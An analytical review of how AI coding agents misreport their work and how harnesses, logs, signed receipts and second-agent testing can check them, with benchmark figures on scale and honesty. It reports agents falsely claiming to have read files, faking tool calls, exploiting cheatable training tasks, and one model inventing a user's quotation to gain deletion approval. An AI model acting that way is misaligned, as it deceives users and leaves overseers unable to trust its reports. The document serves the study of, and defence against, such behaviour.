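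The log can be more accurate than the transcript. If a colleague edits client.py without telling the agent, the transcript does not show the change, but the harness finds the new fingerprint in step 4.

Ordinary software can carry out the first four steps with almost no overhead. Step 5 is harder, because someone has to divide the report into claims and decide what each one needs. The step also misses omissions, since a report that never mentions legacy.py contains no claim about it to flag. The harness can fix this by adding its own line to the report, such as "Current version read in full: 2 of 5 files", which doesn't depend on the model's honesty or memory.

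### Refusing edits to unread files

Some coding agents already keep part of this log to stop the model from changing files it has not seen. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the model must read a file in the current conversation before editing it. A read doesn't count if the tool returned only part of the file with a notice that it was cut short. Viewing a file with a simple shell command counts if the command printed any of the file's text. A search that prints one line therefore seems to be enough, which is about as lenient as OverclaimBench's standard for touching a file.

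A separate rule requires the model to quote the passage it is replacing exactly as it appears in the file. This tests whether the model can reproduce the text, not just whether the harness sent it. A model that has never seen the file will rarely quote it correctly, though it might guess a familiar line of code.

Anthropic has relaxed the reading rule for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These models can edit an unread file if they could have read it without asking the user for permission. If a file has changed since the model last read it, the edit can still succeed when the quoted passage matches the current contents in exactly one place. The harness then notifies the model that the file contains other changes.

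These rules track reads only to control edits, so they don't stop a model from claiming to have read a file it never opened. The Claude models in OverclaimBench made such claims while running in Claude Code.

A faulty record can also leave an agent repeating a failed edit. In one open-source coding agent, the harness refused edits 984 times in a week on the grounds that the files had changed. The agent often repeated the same edit without rereading the file, up to 295 times in five minutes. The developer anandgupta42 (2026) traced many such refusals to false alarms in the notes to a later fix. The harness had compared the file's modification time with the computer's clock. On some systems the two differed, typically by 651 milliseconds, and the harness tolerated only 50. One user's agent retried a single file 782 times.

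The fix compares the file's own modification times and allows a two-second difference, so it could miss a real change made within two seconds. *Fix stale edits*, a change to the code editor Zed, treats any difference in modification time as a change, so it could flag a file that was saved again with the same contents. Content fingerprints avoid both problems because they depend only on what the file contains.

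### Linking claims to evidence

An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it, as some OpenAI agents did when they faked tool calls in their transcripts. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that creates a signed receipt after each tool call. The receipt contains fingerprints of the input and output, and the model never receives the secret key used to sign it, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) adds a check that compares the agent's reply with the receipts before the user sees it. If the agent claims to have changed something, a receipt from the current turn must support the claim. The receipts also distinguish a request that the harness rejected from a tool that ran and failed.

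Receipts work well for claims such as "I sent the email", but a conclusion drawn from many files and tests needs a longer chain of evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds such chains with a separate program that runs alongside an unmodified agent. The program copies the session's messages, tool calls and results. A second model groups these into units of work and adds labelled links between them, showing for example that a command produced a plot, a test checked a code change or a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the final report and follow the links back to the original output.

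In one case study, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing nodes, and added a safeguard and a test for it. In its closing message, the agent reported only a single passing test run, but a reviewer could see from the graph which behaviours had been tested and by which tests.

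The copied records are reliable, but the links are the second model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that the links can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so the interface always gives access to the original records. They present two case studies but do not measure whether reviewers find more errors or work faster.

*EviGraph* (2026), a system for research agents, applies a similar idea while the agents are still working. It keeps a claim only if a complete chain of evidence supports it, and its components must report insufficient evidence instead of inferring what is missing. But models extract the claims and judge the evidence, so this rule is only as reliable as their judgement.

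### Recording why the agent acted

A log of commands does not show why the agent ran them. An agent may run a test because it expects a particular failure or because it wants to confirm finished work, and the command looks the same in both cases. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) argue that a useful record must also include the decision the agent was facing, the evidence it had before and after the action, and the change it expected.

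One experimental coding agent requires the model to label each shell command with one of seven purposes, such as collecting information, testing a hypothesis or verifying finished work, and to give a reason of at least 20 characters before the command runs. To test a hypothesis, the model must also state the hypothesis and what would prove it wrong. The harness rejects any command without this information. It can also catch contradictions, such as a command labelled "collecting information" that deletes files.

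In one run, a model wrote that a summary should count four customers, but the instructions required a count across all orders, which gave seven. A supervisor reading the stated reasons could have caught the mistake before the final check failed. Beyond this run and two successful examples, there is little evidence for the design, and every declaration uses extra tokens. A declared purpose is also a self-report, so the model can invent it. The main advantage of declaring it is that the model states what it expects before it sees the result and cannot quietly adjust the expectation afterwards.

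### Knowledge with an expiry check

An agent may also rely on a statement that somebody wrote long before the run, such as "VIP customers get 10% off orders above 100". In *Executable Code Knowledge*, Gao (2026) links each such statement to the code that implements it and the tests that support it. The system stores fingerprints of the code, the statement, the conditions under which it applies and the description of its supporting tests. A statement is fresh if all four fingerprints match those from the last successful validation. It is valid if it is fresh and all its tests pass.

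Gao tested this on 17 such objects in three small Python libraries. The system detected all 50 deliberate changes to the code, statements or test commands, and raised no false alarms for 17 unrelated edits elsewhere in the same files. A plain text file containing the same statements detected none of the 50, but it had no way to detect changes, so this comparison mainly confirms that the system's mechanism works.

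An earlier version fingerprinted the whole file and failed on the unrelated edits. The minimal log above has the same weakness, since correcting a spelling mistake in client.py would mark everything the agent had read in that file as out of date. Gao solved this by fingerprinting each function separately. However, this can miss relevant changes, because editing one function can change the behaviour of another that calls it without changing the caller's fingerprint.

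The stored tests also helped models choose which tests to run. In 11 planning tasks, a model given the full objects named exactly the right tests in nine, but in only one when Gao hid the supporting tests. The model got all 11 right when given the same information as plain text rules, so the structured objects helped it no more than text did. Their benefit was that the system could detect when the text was out of date. They also take work, since a person has to write or approve each one, and Gao recommends them only for especially important code.

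### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that some external record is necessary because a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible fabrications. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it does not.

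Suppose the model works from the question q alone, and honesty means giving the right response with probability at least 1 − ε. It would then need

P(correct answer | q) ≥ 1 − ε and P(decline | q) ≥ 1 − ε.

The model cannot tell which world it is in, so both conditions must hold at once. Together they require the probabilities of the two responses to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which exceeds 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. But the responses are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

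This result doesn't apply to an agent that can look the study up, but Mason and Anand's other result does. It assumes that checking a plausible fabrication would take more resources than the supervisor has for checking. The supervisor then sees the same text in both worlds and has to give the same reward, so the reward cannot teach the model to treat them differently. Adding supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

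The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, so its importance depends on how often they hold. They fit the case of a user who reads "I reviewed all five files" and has no access to the run. They are less convincing as a limit on training, because a model might learn honesty from claims that a supervisor has the resources to check and then apply it to other claims. The proof does not rule this out. Mason and Anand say the result concerns supervision of models already in use, not retraining for honesty.

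A log of reads breaks the assumption about cost, because checking whether the agent opened legacy.py takes only a single look-up. Mason and Anand likewise exclude systems that export records of what a model retrieved. They test a different extra channel, the model's uncertainty about each token as it writes. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, this uncertainty, called entropy, is

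H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The researchers asked four small open-weight models 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Entropy separated good answers from bad ones with a score of 0.757, where 0.5 is chance. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The researchers then simulated a supervisor who could check only some answers and replaced any fabrication found with a refusal. Without any checks, 75.8% of responses were correct.

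| How the supervisor chose what to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Entropy, plus look-ups for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Exporting entropy added about 2.4% to the cost of running the models but improved on using length alone by only 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. For citations, the signal was reversed, because the models wrote invented references more fluently than real ones. Models can also easily write "I have read every file", so entropy might well miss a false claim of this kind. Many developers of leading models don't export the probabilities needed to calculate entropy. A log is a cheaper and more direct way to check claims about reading.

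### A second agent to test the work

A log can show that a test ran and passed, but not that the test could have exposed an error. Agents often write weak tests for their own code, so one remedy is to have a separate agent write them. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared the two approaches. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, including a room-booking system, and wrote its own tests. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, then wrote tests from the specification. Once these tests were final, it saw the code and could add more.

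To measure how much the tests could detect, the researchers used versions of the services with 46 planted faults. The basic tests that the builder had received did not catch any of these faults. The researchers ran the experiment five times for each service.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected | Extra tokens per service and run |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 |
| Second copy, from the specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
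| Second copy, from the specification and code together | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Second copy, from the specification first and then the code | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification first and then the code | 85.1% | 70,000 |

The second copy's full set of tests did better than the builder's on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. Where they differed, it was typically because the builder had programmed an interaction correctly but never tested it. For example, the payment service had to recognise a repeated payment request even if the user had logged out and back in. The builder's code did this, but its tests would not have failed if a later change had broken it.

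Starting fresh mattered more here than using a different developer's model. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the job.

The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the extra tests improved the evidence but fixed no errors. The tests also used more tokens and raised false alarms. If the researchers had released a program only when every test passed, the second copy's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Most of the tests that raised these alarms were valid, but the researchers' harness had called them incorrectly and recorded each one as a failure. When the harness ran them properly, the number of blocked programs fell to eight. In one run, the builder correctly diagnosed the fault in the harness and refused to change its program. An agent that always deferred to the external record would have tried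 to fix a program that already worked.

### What a log cannot establish

A complete log proves that a file's contents entered the context, but not that the model understood or used them. In OverclaimBench, agents missed about a sixth of the planted defects even when they had received every relevant line. A model can also cite a passage while answering from memory. If developers reward agents for complete logs, they may get agents that open every file but pay attention to few of them.

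A claim can also cite the wrong entry. Suppose the agent states client.py's timeout and cites R1, which records its reading of server.py. The entry exists, is complete and up to date, so a program that checks only those properties will accept the citation. Comparing the filenames would catch this mistake, but not a citation of the right file for something that isn't in it. Fingerprints help when an agent attaches a result to the wrong version. In Yang and colleagues' example, where an agent wrongly reported that a fix was live, a log would have shown that the healthy test result belonged to an older version.

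The log also records what the model has received, not what is still in its context. After compaction, client.py may count as "seen" although none of its text remains. If a subagent read the file, the main agent may never have seen it. Each entry should therefore record which agent received the text and whether that agent still has it.

### Does the agent know, or only the harness?

Whether a system with such a log localises itself depends on how the log is used. If only the user sees it, the user knows which files the agent opened, but the agent may be as mistaken about this as before. If the harness uses the log to block edits and correct the report, the model and harness together track the evidence and act on it. By the definition used here, the combined system then localises itself, even if the model contributes nothing.

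The harness can also put the record into the context, where the model can use it to decide what to do next. Claude Code, for example, adds a notice when the model has received only part of a file. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an interface that leaves a faulty tool result in place and attaches a receipt describing the problem.

A model that uses a log to keep track of files is like a person who ticks them off on a checklist. Someone who wants a trustworthy file review can judge the model and log as one system. But anyone who wants to predict what the same model will do in another harness needs to know whether its ability depends on the log, because the model will lose that ability if the new harness doesn't keep one.

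*Before Agents Decide* suggests a way to separate the model's contribution from the log's. It distinguishes the actions an agent takes to improve its evidence from the tools and interfaces that make those actions possible, and proposes comparing agents that are explicitly told to take such an action with agents that merely have it available. Researchers could give two copies of an agent the same log and tell only one to consult it before reporting. If only that copy reports accurately, the model can use the log but does not consult it when needed unless told to.

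## Whether larger models would solve it

An external log would matter less if larger models learned to track their own evidence. Testing whether they do requires separating the effect of size from everything else that differs between models. Here, "scaling alone" means increasing a model's parameters, training data of the same kind and computing power while keeping its training objective and harness the same. The objective includes the graders that reward the model's behaviour.

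In principle, scaling alone could make false reports rarer or more common. In the earlier model of rewards, a false claim of a full review has the highest expected reward when its expected penalty, pL, is smaller than both the effort of finishing, k, and the deduction for admitting a gap, d. If k = 3, d = 2, L = 10 and the grader has a 15% chance of catching the claim, the expected penalty is 1.5 and the false claim is the best option. If the work is easier for a larger model and k falls to 1, finishing becomes the best option. But if the larger model also writes more convincing reports and the grader catches only 5% of false ones, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 and the false claim is the best option again.

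Graders sometimes fall behind the models they grade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes an audit of the tasks that train the model to operate a computer. About half the tasks rewarded cheating or left open a way to cheat. Anthropic had missed this partly because it had tested the tasks on older, less capable models, which could not find some of the shortcuts.

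Comparisons of released models rarely isolate scale, because companies change many things at once and keep most of them secret. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. The harness can also treat models from one family differently. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report that the version of Claude Code they tested gave Opus 5, and no other model, an instruction not to call subagents unless the user asked. In their main study, Opus 5 never used subagents, while Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs and Fable 5 in 44.

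### Tiers of the same model family

OverclaimBench includes three tiers of Claude and three of GPT-5.6, listed here from the least to the most capable in each family.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report | Misleading reports per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 100 | 62 of 75 (82.7%) | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 36 of 61 (59.0%) | 36 |
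| Claude Fable 5 | 47 of 100 | 40 of 53 (75.5%) | 40 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 of 100 | 75 of 78 (96.2%) | 75 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 of 100 | 74 of 82 (90.2%) | 74 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 of 100 | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 56 |

In each family, the top tier produced fewer misleading reports than the bottom tier, mainly because it finished more reviews. When a model left a review incomplete, the chance of a misleading report did not fall steadily from tier to tier.

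Opus 5's apparent advantage disappeared when Smyth and colleagues reran the same jobs with subagents prohibited. In those runs, 75.0% of its incomplete runs were misleading, compared with 60.8% for Sonnet 5 and 64.9% for Fable 5. The three GPT models stayed between 93% and 96%. The researchers found no effect of capability on misleading reports in either family, but they could have missed a moderate one, since Opus 5 had only 28 incomplete runs without subagents and 6 with them. The models' incomplete runs are also not directly comparable, because a more capable model probably leaves only the harder jobs unfinished.

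A change in the prompt may have mattered more than moving from one model tier to another. The instruction that prohibited subagents also told the agent to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself". With this instruction, Opus 5 touched every file in 72 runs, up from 39 in the main study, where it hadn't used subagents either. That increase is larger than the one from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5 in the main study. The instruction is the most likely cause, but this isn't certain because the two sets of runs come from separate experiments.

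The two GLM models offer a slightly cleaner comparison because both ran in Claude Code through the same provider. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which is presumably smaller, each touched every file in 40 of 100 runs. In the other 60 runs for each model, GLM-5.3 misled the user 39 times and Flash 40 times. Their training may differ, but these results show no sign that the larger model reports more honestly.

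### What system cards report

Newer models do better on their developers' own tests of false reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OverclaimBench. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting of the work, Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra.

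These are large improvements, but OpenAI does not attribute them to size. It describes changes to Astra's alignment, from the mix of text in its initial training to the grading in its reinforcement learning. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products include to discourage this kind of deception, so users of those products should see lower rates for both models.

A ratio is also a poor guide to how far to trust a single report. Suppose a model completed as many OverclaimBench reviews as Sol but misled the user a quarter as often when it left a gap. Sol completed 41 reviews and wrote 56 misleading reports. Assuming that reports on complete reviews disclose no gap, 42% of Sol's reports with no stated gap came from complete reviews. For the improved model the figure would be about 75%, which is much better, but one in four of these reports would still hide a gap.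 Smyth and colleagues did not test Astra, so its actual rate on such jobs could be higher or lower.

Anthropic's results are more mixed. Its audit found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to state something false when it judged the harm to be low. An earlier comparison also shows no steady gain with capability. Anthropic described Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour, a much broader category than false reports, as similar to that of the older Opus 4.8.

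Stronger models still sometimes invent sources. In one case, Anthropic asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a user had written "well done Claude!", made up the user's name and reset the counter. In another case, it needed a user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored.

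A good score on one kind of report may not carry over to another. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to a digital agency's summary of the Fable 5 system card (Digital Applied, 2026). Yet Fable 5 misled the user in three-quarters of its incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but Fable 5's low rate on code summaries did not extend to long file reviews.

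A more capable model is not always more cautious about answering. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, but it declined to answer less often when Anthropic tested both on factual questions without letting them look anything up. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. This result is an analogy for file reviews rather than evidence about them, because knowing a fact differs from knowing which files one has opened.

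### Source monitoring and active parameters

Some evidence suggests that size helps a model tell its own words from words it received. Ranjan and colleagues tested a version of Llama 4 that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Llama 3.3 has fewer parameters in total but uses all 70 billion for every token.

Llama 3.3 could tell its own words from supplied ones after a delay and without feedback, scoring 2.0 after 10 word pairs and 1.6 after 20. A score of 0 means that a model cannot tell them apart, and most of the other models scored close to 0. Llama 4 was the largest model in the study but did about as well as smaller ones on several measures. Ranjan and colleagues infer that active parameters matter more than total parameters, and call scale alone "the wrong lever" for improving self-knowledge.

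That phrase fits only the total parameter count. If performance depends on active parameters, a model with more of them should do better, which is a form of scaling. The inference is weak because it rests on six models, only one of which uses just part of its network at a time, and because the Llama models differ in training as well as size. Size also explained little about which models recognised their own messages in Li and colleagues' experiments.

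### The semantic laundering theorem

Measurements of today's models cannot rule out that much larger ones would behave differently, but an argument based on how agents are structured could. Two papers from 2026 make such an argument.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that agents give some statements more authority than they deserve, and that better models cannot prevent this. In one of their examples, a medical agent calls an "expert" tool for a diagnosis. The tool is another language model, which guesses pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The harness returns the guess as a tool result, the agent treats it as an observation, and the user receives it as a fact. The guess gained authority by passing through a trusted interface, without any further examination of the patient.

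Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The agent's own statements and the outputs of its tools belong to the same type, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. The system decides whether to assert a statement, qualify it or withhold it, and text written by a model can influence that decision.

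Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that scaling cannot remove the problem. In their proof, the agent writes a statement p₁ and sends it to a tool that contains a second model, which returns p₂. The system accepts p₂ as an observation and uses it to decide whether the agent may assert p₁, so model-generated text has helped to justify other model-generated text. A stronger second model would not change any step of this argument.

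The assumptions only partly describe a real coding agent. Statements and tool outputs are not fully interchangeable, because role markers separate the agent's text from tool results, although models also rely on style to tell them apart and so don't always follow the markers. The assumption about tool results is close to how many harnesses work, but it does no harm when the tool is a file reader. Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish tools that observe the world, such as database queries and sensors, from tools that generate statements, and they accept that the observing tools provide real observations. Reading the contents of legacy.py is an observation of this kind. The last assumption fits less well, because a coding agent usually has no separate step that decides what it may assert. The model writes the report itself, though text from other models can influence it.

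The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent's direct reading of files. It more closely fits subagents, whose reports reach the main agent through a tool call. Even there, "circular" is too strong if the subagent opened the files itself, because its report then adds evidence the main agent did not have.

The conclusion about scale also depends on a definition. Romanchuk and Bondar count a statement as better supported only if it gains new observations or inference rules that someone has independently validated. By that definition, a more reliable model adds no support, however often it is right. But users have good reason to care about reliability. If a subagent reports "all files read" in 99% of cases where it is true and 1% where it is false, the report is strong evidence. It would be no evidence if the subagent made it equally often in both cases. A larger model could widen the gap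 between the two rates, which would make the report better evidence.

They propose changing the harness so that it labels each tool by type and does not count generated statements as observations. These labels would still miss documents that an agent invents, saves and then opens, as some agents did in Guo and colleagues' tests. To catch those, the harness would also have to record who wrote each document.

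### Words and numbers a model has in mind

The other argument concerns things a model claims to remember but has never written down. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. A model that really had one number in mind, and answered honestly, would satisfy

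P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the models, so they almost always answered "no", whatever the number. Size made no consistent difference. The totals for Llama 3.1 were 0.98 with 8 billion parameters, 0.47 with 70 billion and 1.20 with 405 billion. A total near 1 does not prove that a model has a number in mind. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 on this test, but 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

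Huang and colleagues also tested models with a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, then follows instructions to copy, move and discard them. If it does this correctly, the last number left matches one it set aside earlier. Models that answered without written reasoning got a match in 0% to 26% of trials. Models trained to reason at length did better, from 36% for o4-mini to 100% for DeepSeek-R1. But they may not have remembered any numbers, because a reasoning model can choose four at the end, write them down, work through every step and still get a match.

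Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, try to prove that some hidden information is out of reach for any model that sees only the public conversation. Suppose the model hosts a game of Hangman and the player has uncovered "_uzz". The secret word could be "buzz" or "fuzz". When the player guesses B, the right reply depends on which word the model chose. But the model's reply y depends only on the earlier conversation H and the new guess x:

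y ~ π(· | H, x).

These are the same for both words, so the model cannot reply correctly in both cases. More parameters would change π but would not add the missing information.

The proof assumes that the model can choose among different secret words. A model that always picked "fuzz" would answer every guess consistently, and the player would still have to work out the word. The proof also doesn't cover agents that keep private records. For example, Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each call, and an agent that can write files could save the word in one.

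Baldelli and colleagues played four turns of a game and then copied the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked about five possible answers, including the one the model had revealed. The model passed if it confirmed that answer and rejected the rest. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden diagnosis. The researchers ran each game 50 times per model, both without private memory and with a harness that made the model update a short private note after every reply.

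| Share of games passed | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, no private memory | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, private note | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Diagnosis, no private memory | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Diagnosis, private note | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

Without private memory, the larger model in each pair did at least slightly better than the smaller one, but it never passed more than about a quarter of the games. In most cases, adding a note helped far more than using a larger model, and larger models made better use of the note. When models chose for themselves whether to update the note, their Hangman scores fell to between 12% and 78%.

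### Looking up a file in the transcript

Checking whether a file was opened differs from remembering a secret word. If two runs differ only in whether the agent opened legacy.py, and the full transcript is still in the context, the model receives different text in each run, so some rule exists that gives the right answer in both. With the secret words "buzz" and "fuzz", the text is the same, so no such rule exists. By this test, neither impossibility argument rules out an agent correctly reporting what it has read while its history is intact. This may no longer hold after compaction, because both runs can produce the same summary.

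Attention should be able to do the lookup. As the model writes the name legacy.py, it can give high scores to earlier tokens with the same name and to the tool result that followed them. It must also distinguish a result that contains the file's text from a folder listing or a refused request, which role markers and the surrounding words help it do. Recognising that a file never arrived is harder, as AbsenceBench suggests. This is an inference from how attention works, and none of the experiments above tested it on files. The closest evidence is that Afendulev and colleagues' models could report whether a document had been present, and that Claude Opus 5 once accurately described its reading of 74 proofs.

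Larger models may well make fewer mistakes in such lookups, and small gains in accuracy matter when there are many files. If errors are independent, a model that checks 240 files will get them all right in 9% of runs when each lookup is 99% accurate, and in 79% of runs when each is 99.9% accurate. But a model needs to notice only one skipped file to avoid claiming a complete review. Better lookups would help most with giving exact accounts of coverage and noticing very small gaps. Many of the overclaims in OverclaimBench concerned large gaps.

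A model may fail to use information even when it is in the context. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 games. Repeating the object's name at every step raised the figure only to 21.0%, and also supplying the correct rankings of weight, size and so on raised it only to 27.5%. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones would probably do better, but its failures were not all due to a missing memory. The smaller GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in every game.

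### What each kind of change could fix

Several failures can lead to the same false report, and scaling affects them differently. The table lists the plausible effects of each kind of change. Most entries are inferences, because few experiments vary one factor at a time.

| Failure | Larger model | Different training | Different harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops before opening every file | Probably helps, since long jobs become easier | Reward full coverage | Assign subagents, or list the unopened files |
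| The history is intact but the agent does not consult it | Makes the lookup more accurate, but may not make the agent do it | Reward reports that match the transcript | Put the list of opened files in the context |
| The agent has noticed a gap but leaves it out | No clear reason to help | Stop penalising honest admissions | Add a line on coverage to every report |
| Compaction or a subagent's report has dropped the information | Writes better summaries, but cannot recover what they omit | Reward "I don't know" and reopening files | Keep a log outside the context |
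| A file changed without notice | Cannot detect the change without rereading | Reward rereading before the report | Compare fingerprints |
| A test cannot expose the error | May write better tests | Reward tests that catch planted faults | Have a second agent write tests |

The case for larger models is strongest where agents struggle with the work itself. A model that finishes every review has no omissions to report, and one that understands a specification will misread it less often. But a model that does better work does not necessarily know more about what it has done. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most successful agent in Wang and colleagues' coding tasks, but the results of its own final tests barely predicted whether its code was correct.

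Training can help more when the agent could report accurately but tends not to. The improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra are encouraging, although OpenAI changed too much at once to show which part of the training caused them. The record after o3 suggests some caution, because a model can learn to report that a task is impossible and still hide that it skipped part of a task that was possible.

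When the information never reaches the model, only the harness can supply it, though developers can train the model to request it. Changing the harness is also the quickest option for developers, because it does not require a new model.

Researchers could measure the effect of scaling alone by training several sizes of an open-weight model on the same mix of data, with the same graders, and running them in the same harness. To separate honest reporting from finishing more work, they could stop each agent at the same point in a review, with the same files unopened, and ask for its report. If larger models' reports mentioned the unopened files more often, scaling alone would be improving the reports. If this happened only when the graders had checked transcripts during training, the improvement would depend on the training objective as well as on size.
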